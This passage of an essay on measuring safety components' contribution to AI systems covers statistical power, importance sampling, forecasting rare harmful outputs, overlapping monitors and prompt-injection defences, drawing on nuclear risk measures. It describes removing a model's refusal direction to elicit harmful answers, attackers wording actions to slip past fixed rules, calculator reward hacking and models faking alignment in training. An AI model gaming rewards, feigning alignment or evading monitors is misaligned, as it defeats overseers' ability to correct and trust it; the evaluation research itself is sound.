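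Features also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion, an abnormal pattern in the breast tissue, made a missed finding more likely even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Without that adjustment, the study could have attributed the misses to the wrong feature. With chatbots, long conversations may also be more likely to involve distress, so a loss in the slice of long conversations could be due to the topic. Separating the two requires slicing by both at once, and each added feature makes the slices much smaller. Five features with four values each make 1,024 combinations, which leaves about ten items per combination in a benchmark of 10,000.

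With ten items, one changed result moves the score by 10 points. Even published category scores can be unstable. In OpenAI's March card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 7.1 points below GPT-5.2 Instant on graphic violence. In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 10.1 points above GPT-5.2 Instant on what appears to be the same test, now called gore. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary somewhat, so part of the reversal may reflect real changes in the models. Because subgroup scores can be unstable, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, asks developers to report a confidence interval for every subgroup.

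A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that a slice is safe. In the May card, the hate score fell by 7.7 points and counted as comparable, while the sexual content score fell by only 5.1 and counted as worse. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items whose result flipped and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly between losses and gains. Five losses and no gains would come up by chance about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cut-off. Removing a component could therefore turn every item in a five-item slice from a pass to a failure without producing a significant result.

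Searching many slices causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests will produce at least one about 34% of the time, and a hundred almost certainly will. Eight tests would produce two or more only about 6% of the time, so chance alone probably doesn't explain both categories that worsened in the May card.

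The standard correction for testing many slices divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of slices. With a hundred slices, a slice would then need 12 losses and no gains to count, which makes severe failures in a small slice even harder to detect. It's usually better to search on one set of cases and check the result on another, as Eyuboglu and colleagues and Bissoto and colleagues do. If removing a filter seems to cause more failures in long Swahili conversations, the team can collect new conversations of that kind and run them with and without the filter. This takes some extra testing, but a false alarm will usually disappear on the new cases.

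## Why a test of ordinary size misses a rare contribution

New cases can confirm or rule out a suspicion about one slice, but a team may see nothing suspicious in an ordinary benchmark run. In the earlier example, removing component C lowered the score on a 10,000-item benchmark by 0.08 points, with both scores treated as exact. A real run only estimates how often a system succeeds, and at scores near 98% that estimate varies by more than the 0.08 points C contributes.

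The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a pass-fail score p on n items:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.98 and n at 10,000, the standard error of each score is 0.14 points. If the team tests the two versions on separate samples of items, chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.2 points. C's contribution is less than half of that, so the version without C would get the higher score in about a third of such comparisons. A difference usually counts as statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors, here 0.39 points. Removing C would produce a significant result about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a change with no effect. To detect the loss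 in four comparisons out of five, the team would need about 490,000 items in each run.

Even a much larger gap, such as 2 points between models on a few thousand items, is often within the range of chance, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results. Its reanalysis of a public comparison found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Reported error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

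### No significant difference

As with a single slice, it would be a mistake to conclude from a non-significant result that the component does nothing. Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors about this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, and it is still common enough that Halsey (2025) repeats the warning for biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. A significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect, but not for it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers who treat two non-significant results as a successful replication can almost always succeed by keeping their samples small. Similarly, a developer who wants to remove a filter could get a reassuring result by running a small test.

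Halsey recommends equivalence testing, among other methods. The team first decides the largest loss it would accept, then concludes that the component is dispensable only if the data rule out a larger one. The team must therefore show that the loss is acceptable before removing the component, and running a small test no longer makes removal easier to justify.

An equivalence test on the mean can still pass a removal that causes losses among the rare requests. Suppose the team measures a fall of 0.08 points in the mean and has decided to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points. The interval used in a standard equivalence test runs from a gain of 0.25 points to a loss of 0.41, which is within that limit, so C's removal passes. The team therefore has to set a separate acceptable loss for the rare requests.

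### When a test finds no failures

A team might instead ignore the mean, count only severe failures, and find none. If each trial fails with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

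After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a product that handles a million such requests daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. After a perfect result on 40 conversations, rare-case coverage could still be as low as roughly 92%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a study of AI judges that check the output of educational software, had only 12 cases in its smallest set of deliberately obvious severe failures. All 12 were caught, but the lower limit for the true capture rate was 73.5%.

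The rule assumes independent trials. Forty rewordings of one conversation contain much less information than forty different conversations, because a system that handles one rewording safely will probably handle many of the others safely too.

### The size of a comparison

Deciding on a removal usually means comparing two failure rates. Suppose the system fails on 1 in 100,000 cases with a component and on 5 in 100,000 without it. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of cases needed for each version is approximately:

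n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance test at the 5% level, which allows for a change in either direction. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. The test therefore needs about 294,000 cases for each version, or 588,000 in total. The team would then expect about 3 failures with the component and 15 without it.

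With only 10,000 cases for each version, the expected number of failures is 0.1 with the component and 0.5 without it. More than half the time, the team would see no failures in either run and might report that the two versions were equally safe, even though removing the component had multiplied the failure rate by five. If both rates were ten times lower, the test would need ten times as many cases.

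Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size takes 10 million cases. Two models that both score above 99.9% can still differ in failure rate by more than a factor of two. On variants of one mathematics problem, they estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for one such model and 0.0614% for another.

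### Paired comparisons

These calculations assume that the two versions are tested on different items. Testing both on the same items removes the risk that one gets an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired design and calculating the statistics from the difference between the two scores on each item.

In a paired comparison, the noise comes from items that flip between safe and unsafe, and the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the total number of items. If removing C changes nothing else, eight items flip, all from safe to unsafe. If flips were equally likely in either direction, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. The loss is therefore clear when both versions answer the same 10,000 items, although two separate samples would hide it.

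That is the best case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even an unchanged system can pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. If 100 other items flip for this reason, about half in each direction, the standard error is about 10 items, and C's eight losses can no longer be distinguished from chance. If every item had the same 2% chance of failing on each attempt, about 390 items would flip and pairing wouldn't help.

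Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger in a paired comparison, so averaging several answers to each question makes differences much easier to detect. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

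For many filters, a team can remove prediction noise from the comparison by saving the model's answers once and checking which of them the filter would have blocked. Every flip is then due to the filter. This method doesn't work if blocking one answer changes what happens next, as it can in an agent's run. It also doesn't work for a training stage, because the models with and without that stage each write their own answers.

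Pairing also can't make up for missing cases. The team could see C's effect because the benchmark contained ten of the rare requests. If only 1 in 100,000 real requests is of this kind, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none.

### Importance sampling

A test can also make failures more common and then correct the result for the increase, a method called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

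They first showed why one answer per request isn't enough. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave only its single most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

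Errors by the judge, the model that labelled answers as harmful, could explain some of that rise. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a request that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. The judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, which suggests its error rate on ordinary refusals was much lower than 1 in 10,000. The judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

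To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model. They compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction as the model generates text. They can also blend the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or use the altered model to generate only the first few words. They choose the settings that should make the final estimate least noisy.

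The altered model gives harmful answers much more often, so each one has to count for less. Its weight is the probability that the original model would write that answer, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights, divided by the total number of answers drawn.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the altered model does so once in 10, and every harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 draws, the altered model produces about 50 harmful answers. Their weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 draws gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, the team would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answers.

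In practice the weights vary, which adds noise. Angell and colleagues still report that they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They checked it against plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request. That check is unreliable for rarer failures, so their much lower estimates, some below 1 in a billion, have little direct support.

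Importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model seldom produces. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and explain that it can make estimates unstable or badly wrong. Their method trains the altered model instead of steering it, and they tested it on events as rare as 1 in a billion whose probabilities had been calculated independently. Those events were things like particular words appearing in the output of two small models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on safety failures in a large one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

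A team could use Angell and colleagues' method to measure a filter's contribution with one set of draws. The weights of all harmful answers give the failure rate without the filter, and the weights of the harmful answers that the filter lets through give the rate with it. Under-coverage would make the filter look better than it is if the altered model wrote mostly blunt harmful answers, which the filter catches, while the original model's rare failures were subtle. To measure a training stage's contribution, the team would have to estimate the failure rates of two models, each with its own sampling error.

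Angell and colleagues compare whole models. They suggest that their method could help evaluate safeguards, but they don't test this, and apparently nobody has yet published an ablation of a safety component that uses it. The method also requires the model's weights, which most outside researchers don't have for commercial models. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only a system's answers, so it could in principle test a product with its filters attached. They have used it to study excessively long or repetitive answers, and they caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often such answers would occur in real use.

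### Forecasting the worst request

Angell and colleagues' basic estimate covers one request at a time, and it can change greatly with the wording. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts. For one harmless-looking rewording of the question, the estimate was 19%. A product that receives millions of requests will eventually get the dangerous wording, even if no test included it.

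In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, try to predict how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to get a harmful answer. They estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each request in a small test and keep the ten highest values. They then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they expect these points to lie close to a straight line, and they extend that line to the size of the deployment.

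Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1 in 100 have a p of at least 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third between the two, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000, both far higher than the p of any request in the test.

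Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests, written by another model, for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. On average the forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test requests. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 20 with 1,000.

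Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller experiment used answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku actually wrote. The forecasts there correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

A team could use the same test requests to make one forecast with a component and another without it. But if removing the component made the worst request five times more dangerous, errors as large as those Jones and colleagues report could easily hide the change. Using the same requests might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this. They checked their forecasts on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not gone through the later stages of training, but they didn't measure what those stages contributed.

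Their closest test of a comparison used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous requests on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. This suggests that the forecasts could reveal the loss of a very strong component but would often miss the loss of a weaker one.

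### Judges and realistic requests

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so these tests usually depend on an automated judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the failure rate a judge reports and the true one:

measured rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. True failure rates of 1 and 5 in 100,000 then appear as about 101 and 104 in 100,000. Telling these apart takes about 12 million cases for each version, instead of the 294,000 needed with an error-free judge. The team therefore needs a judge whose false positive rate is well below the failure rate being measured, or another way to find the judge's mistakes.

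This judge would wrongly flag about 294 of 294,000 answers, which a few reviewers could check. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* shows how much such checking can matter. Only 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures before the researchers recalibrated their judges, and 43 of 88 were afterwards. But checking the flags doesn't recover failures that the judge missed.

With importance sampling, even one false alarm can ruin an estimate. An ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1, because both models write it often. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 500 draws as harmful, that adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

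The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt to the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test developed at OpenAI. The researchers take the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, have a new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and set about 3 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

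Realistic requests did not always produce accurate predictions. For calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in an earlier model, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than to the choice of conversations.

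Deployment simulation would suit an ablation well because a team could run versions with and without a component on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues used it to predict how new models would behave, but they did not remove safety components one at a time.

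## Components that overlap or depend on one another

A larger or more realistic test doesn't help when two components cover for each other. In the earlier example, component C was the only protection for ten rare and severe requests on a benchmark of 10,000. Suppose C is a monitor, and the developer adds another monitor, B, that catches exactly the same requests. With component A in place throughout, the results are:

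| Monitors in place | Benchmark mean | Rare requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 97.99% | 90% |
| Only B | 97.99% | 90% |
| Only C | 97.99% | 90% |
| Neither | 97.91% | 10% |

A leave-one-out ablation gives B and C each an average contribution of zero, because each catches everything the other does. In the original example, C's contribution looked small because the mean diluted it. Here, removing either component alone leaves rare-case coverage unchanged, so scoring every slice separately, even on millions of cases, would give the same two zeros. The system can do without either component, but if a team removed both, it would no longer catch eight of the ten requests.

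The team could avoid this by removing one monitor and retesting the system before considering another removal. Once B is gone, C is again the only protection, and removing it cuts coverage from 90% to 10%. But the mean falls by only 0.08 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with two separate runs of 10,000 items. Retesting therefore prevents the mistake only if the team tests the rare slice each time. A large company may also easily skip the retest, because different teams own the two monitors and consult the same table of results, or because someone cites a zero for C measured before B was removed.

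Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but partial overlap has a similar effect. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, describes an artificial case with two equally noisy copies of one signal as inputs. Leave-one-out scoring gave the pair only about half of its joint value, because when one copy was removed, the other made up for part of the loss. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a larger gap inside transformers, the type of network behind language models. On a sorting task, removing certain internal parts one at a time lowered accuracy by about 3.1% each, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. Neither experiment involved safety components, but the same arithmetic applies to removing them.

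### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among the components that produced it. If the components are added one at a time to a system that starts with none of them, a component's Shapley value is the gain when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

In half the orders B comes before C, so B gains 0.08 points and C gains nothing. In the other half C gains 0.08 and B nothing. Each monitor therefore gets 0.04 points, and the two values add up to everything the monitors achieve together. For any number of components n, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the general formula, which in the notation of component i is:

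Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S of other components of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the system's score when it has only the components in S, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Sharing the credit this way is fairer than giving both monitors zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about teams of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. A reasonable method should credit both clones equally, but leave-one-out credits neither because each can do the other's job.

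However, Shapley values don't give rare cases more weight, so the choice of score matters far more here than the method of dividing it. Component A still gets 1.0 point, about 25 times as much as B or C, because the mean counts a nerve-agent request as one item in 10,000. If the team calculates Shapley values from rare-case coverage instead, B and C get 40 points each and A gets none.

A component's Shapley value is also a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. If a component D were the only protection for four other rare requests, its Shapley value would be 0.04 points, the same as B's, but removing D would expose four requests and removing B would expose none. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this with two identical models. Each gets a Shapley value of one half, although either could be removed without any loss, so one can't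 tell from the value that a component is redundant.

Results from a real defence show that this can change a decision. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested customer-support chatbots against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. The chatbots had three defences. The first screened the user's input, the second labelled each piece of text by its source to indicate which instructions the model should obey, and the third checked the answer before the user saw it. The attack success rate was 71.4% with no defences and 11.3% with all three. The researchers tested every combination, which is enough to calculate Shapley values. All figures in the table are percentage points of attack success.

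| Defence | Reduction when used alone | Increase when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 27.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Source labels | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Answer checking | 32.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 |

Source labels have the lowest Shapley value, so a team that had to give up one defence might choose them. Attack success would then rise to 26.7%, compared with 22.4% if the team gave up input screening instead. The test set contained 284 attacks, so part of this difference may be chance. Still, leave-one-out, unlike the Shapley value, measures how much attack success rises when a single component is removed from the full system, which is what the team needs to know.

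The three defences' separate reductions in attack success add up to 79.6 points, which is more than the 71.4% of attacks that succeeded without them, so at least two of the defences must stop some of the same attacks. These figures rule out the paper's conclusion that the defences achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

The number of combinations to test also doubles with each added component, from eight with three components to 1,024 with ten, and each combination needs enough cases to measure a rare failure. In practice, a team will have to choose which components to test together, and the best choices are those meant to stop the same kind of harm.

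### When one component changes another's work

An ablation assumes that there is only one way to run the system without the component. In a sequence of filters there are often several, because the developer also has to decide what happens to the cases the removed filter would have judged.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested the effect of removing a component from BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to stop prompt injection in the tool calls of AI agents. Earlier stages handle the clear cases, and a small classifier judges the borderline ones. They switched the classifier off in different ways and ran the same 25,000 prompts each time. When borderline inputs were treated as allowed, 674 decisions changed. When they were left unresolved, which in this gateway usually means blocked, 135 changed. Under the gateway's own fallback, which treats a missing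 verdict as "malicious", 12 changed.

They then left the classifier in place but overwrote its verdicts, first with "malicious" every time and then with "harmless". The two versions differed on 152 inputs, so the classifier's verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Because all 152 inputs were attacks, a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than a rule that always answers "malicious". Most of the 674 changes came from a new route for the borderline inputs and had little to do with the classifier's judgement. Measuring a component's contribution by removing it can therefore overstate that contribution as well as understate it.

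Teams that report an ablation should say what happened to the affected cases, but few do. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defences and found that researchers had measured contributions by removing or isolating components in 16 of them. Only one study fully stated what happened to the inputs of a removed stage.

One component can also make another look less useful. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about building regulations from official documents. An attacker adds documents with false values, such as a smaller minimum width for an escape stair. One defence is a filter that ignores passages from documents missing from a trusted list. Used alone, it raised the share of correct answers to the targeted questions from 42.1% to 85.7%. With two other defences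 running, it raised the share only from 6.9% to 16.7%.

One of those other defences was a check that withheld any answer the system couldn't confirm from its evidence, which left about three-quarters of all questions unanswered. The filter therefore had few answers to improve. A leave-one-out test on the full system would have put the filter's contribution at 9.7 points (before rounding), although the filter was the only defence that improved accuracy in every combination.

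Removing the evidence check from the full system raised accuracy from 16.7% to 84.3%, but it also raised successful attacks from none to 1.9%, or 4 of 216 answers. Most of the benchmark questions concern life safety, so the developer would have to consider how severe those four errors could be before accepting the gain in accuracy. The low attack rate also depends on keeping the filter. With neither the filter nor the evidence check, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time. Components can also depend on each other in less visible ways. For example, a workaround can hide a fault until someone removes the workaround.

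### Importance measures from nuclear safety

In all of these experiments, every component that is switched on works. In real use, a monitor can go down, which is when a backup is most valuable. Suppose monitors B and C are each down 1% of the time, independently of each other. The system then has no working monitor 0.01% of the time with both installed, but 1% of the time with only C. Removing B therefore makes the unprotected time 100 times as long, even though B's leave-one-out score was zero.

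Nuclear engineers account for backups like this in a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which combinations of failures would then lead to reactor damage. From this they can calculate how much each piece of equipment affects the risk. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) did this for several plants and found that the equipment whose improvement would lower risk the most is not necessarily the equipment whose loss would raise it the most.

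Two common measures reflect that difference. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the present risk that involves the component's failure. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define it as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component's failure has occurred, given that the accident has occurred. Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, define Risk Achievement Worth as the risk if the component always fails, divided by the present risk.

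Suppose a plant's total accident risk is 1 in 10,000 per year. One kind of emergency arises about once in 1,000 years, and only one safeguard, which fails once in 10,000 demands, can keep it from becoming an accident. The probability of such an accident is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million per year. Dividing this by the total risk gives a Fussell-Vesely value of 0.001, which means the safeguard's failure is involved in a thousandth of the present risk.

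Without the safeguard, every such emergency becomes an accident, which adds about 0.001 accidents per year. The total accident frequency rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011 per year, so the Risk Achievement Worth is about 11.

The safeguard scores low on the first measure because it works so well that its failures hardly ever cause an accident. The second measure, Risk Achievement Worth, can be high for the same reason. Vrbanić and colleagues show that it cannot exceed 1 divided by the component's probability of failure. A safeguard that fails half the time can score at most 2, because the present risk already includes most of the danger. One that fails once in 10,000 demands could in principle score 10,000.

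Whether a plant treats this safeguard as important depends on the rule it uses to rank equipment. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the US nuclear regulator, quotes one rule then in use. Under that rule, equipment was highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely value was above 0.005 and its Risk Achievement Worth was above 2, or if either measure alone was high enough (above 0.1 for Fussell-Vesely or above 100 for Risk Achievement Worth). The safeguard in the example doesn't qualify, because its Fussell-Vesely value of 0.001 is too low for the combined test and its Risk Achievement Worth of 11 is too low to qualify alone.

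The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry guide known as NEI 00-04, uses nearly the same thresholds but requires equipment to meet only one of them. It marks equipment as potentially significant if its Fussell-Vesely value is above 0.005 or its Risk Achievement Worth is above 2, so the same safeguard easily qualifies.

The industry guide's rule is the better model for decisions about removal, because a removed component fails every time it is needed. The stricter combination is easier to defend for its original purpose, since plants use these categories to decide which equipment can have looser requirements while it stays in place. If looser maintenance doubled the safeguard's failure rate, the plant's total risk would rise by only 0.1%, whereas removing the safeguard would multiply the risk by eleven. The committee was uneasy about all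 the thresholds and wrote that nobody knew how the choice between them related to accident frequency.

The letter also warns that a group of components can be significant even when no single member is. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's example of three valves, one valve's failure to open has a Risk Achievement Worth of 1.7, below the guide's limit of 2. If all three fail to open together, the value is 54, so the guide has a separate limit of 20 for joint failures. Monitors B and C follow the same pattern on the benchmark. Removing either one leaves the number of unsafe results among the rare requests at one (a ratio of 1), but removing both raises it to nine (a ratio of 9).

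An ablation is close to a measurement of Risk Achievement Worth, since both compare the system without a component to the system as it is, but they include different cases. Across the whole benchmark, removing both monitors raises the number of unsafe results only from about 201 to 209, a ratio of 1.04. A nuclear risk model would give the rare requests their own estimated frequency and a consequence as serious as the accident itself, even if nobody had ever observed one, and would include the times when a component is down. Removing B alone would make it 100 times as likely that neither monitor is working, which is a Risk Achievement Worth of 100.

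Such a model can still be wrong. The committee cautions that incomplete estimates for fires, human error or shutdown periods distort the importance measures, and an AI developer would probably leave out more than a nuclear engineer. The Nuclear Energy Institute could draw on more than 10,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, but a chatbot may have a successor within two months, and its attackers change their methods when they learn that a filter has been removed. To build even a rough model of rare failures, a developer would still have to write down how often it expects a severe request and which components would have to fail, and colleagues could then dispute those estimates.

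### Shared causes of failure

The calculation for B and C assumed that they go down at unrelated times. If a tenth of each monitor's downtime instead has a shared cause, such as a fault in the logs that both read, they are down together about 0.11% of the time, nearly eleven times as often as before. B is still worth having, because C alone would be down 1% of the time, but B now cuts the unprotected time by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of downtime the beta factor. It is hard to estimate, so engineers following the industry guide repeat their calculations with all shared-cause probabilities near the top and then near the bottom of their plausible ranges, to check whether their assumptions understate a component's importance.

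In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI safety methods. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always failed in the same circumstances, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Three methods that fit easily into current training had nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Dung and Mai judged that the same six conditions could make the last two fail, and that five of those six could also make training on human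 ratings fail. The analysis is theoretical and openly tentative, with no measured failure rates, but it gives developers reason to doubt that one training stage will make up for the loss of another.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

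A component's accuracy on its own was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to the others. If an alert to a human reviewer counts as a miss, the rules alone missed 13.9% of actions, and the judges alone missed 13.3% on average. Adding the rules to a group of three judges caught 17 to 28 more actions, depending on the group, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more. An extension to the rules cut their misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of three judges had let through. A developer with all five components would usually lose much less by removing a judge than by removing the rules.

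Some of the overlap between judges probably arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang tried to separate this difficulty from weaknesses the models have in common, but the estimated share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. When deciding whether to remove a judge, the overlap itself matters more than its cause. The cause matters more when choosing a replacement, because a judge from a different developer may avoid a shared weakness and still fail on the hard cases.

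*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are more accurate. Replacing two mediocre judges with two more accurate ones could therefore reduce total mistakes while increasing the share that both judges make. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), researchers combined medical models in groups of three and found that many of the groups' high-risk errors were made by all three members.

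Components that work at different points need not overlap. If each of the three defences in the customer-support chatbots had stopped attacks independently of the others, about 17% of attacks would have got past all three. Only 11.3% did, so the defences complemented each other somewhat.

These figures all come from attacks written in advance. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the fixed rules can word an action so that none of them matches. Only the judges would then check that action, and they tend to miss the same things.

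## Experiments that removed parts of a model while accuracy held

Developers compress a model for much the same reason they drop a safety component: the system becomes cheaper to run and the average score barely changes. They delete parts of the network or store its weights less precisely, check that accuracy has held, and release the smaller or faster version. Researchers can give the original and compressed models the same harmful requests and compare how often each one refuses. Only the compression differs, so this is a controlled test of whether a stable average justifies removing something. Many of the models are open-weight, so other researchers can repeat the test.

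Pruning means deleting parts of a network, either by setting single weights to zero or by removing whole blocks. Quantization, which Dutta and colleagues used in their study of flips, keeps every weight but rounds it.

### Image classifiers that lose a few classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether the small loss of accuracy from compression was spread evenly across all kinds of image. They trained 30 classifiers at each level of pruning to distinguish consistent effects from chance differences between training runs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, accuracy on test images was 76.68% for the unpruned classifiers and 75.87% for those with half their weights removed.

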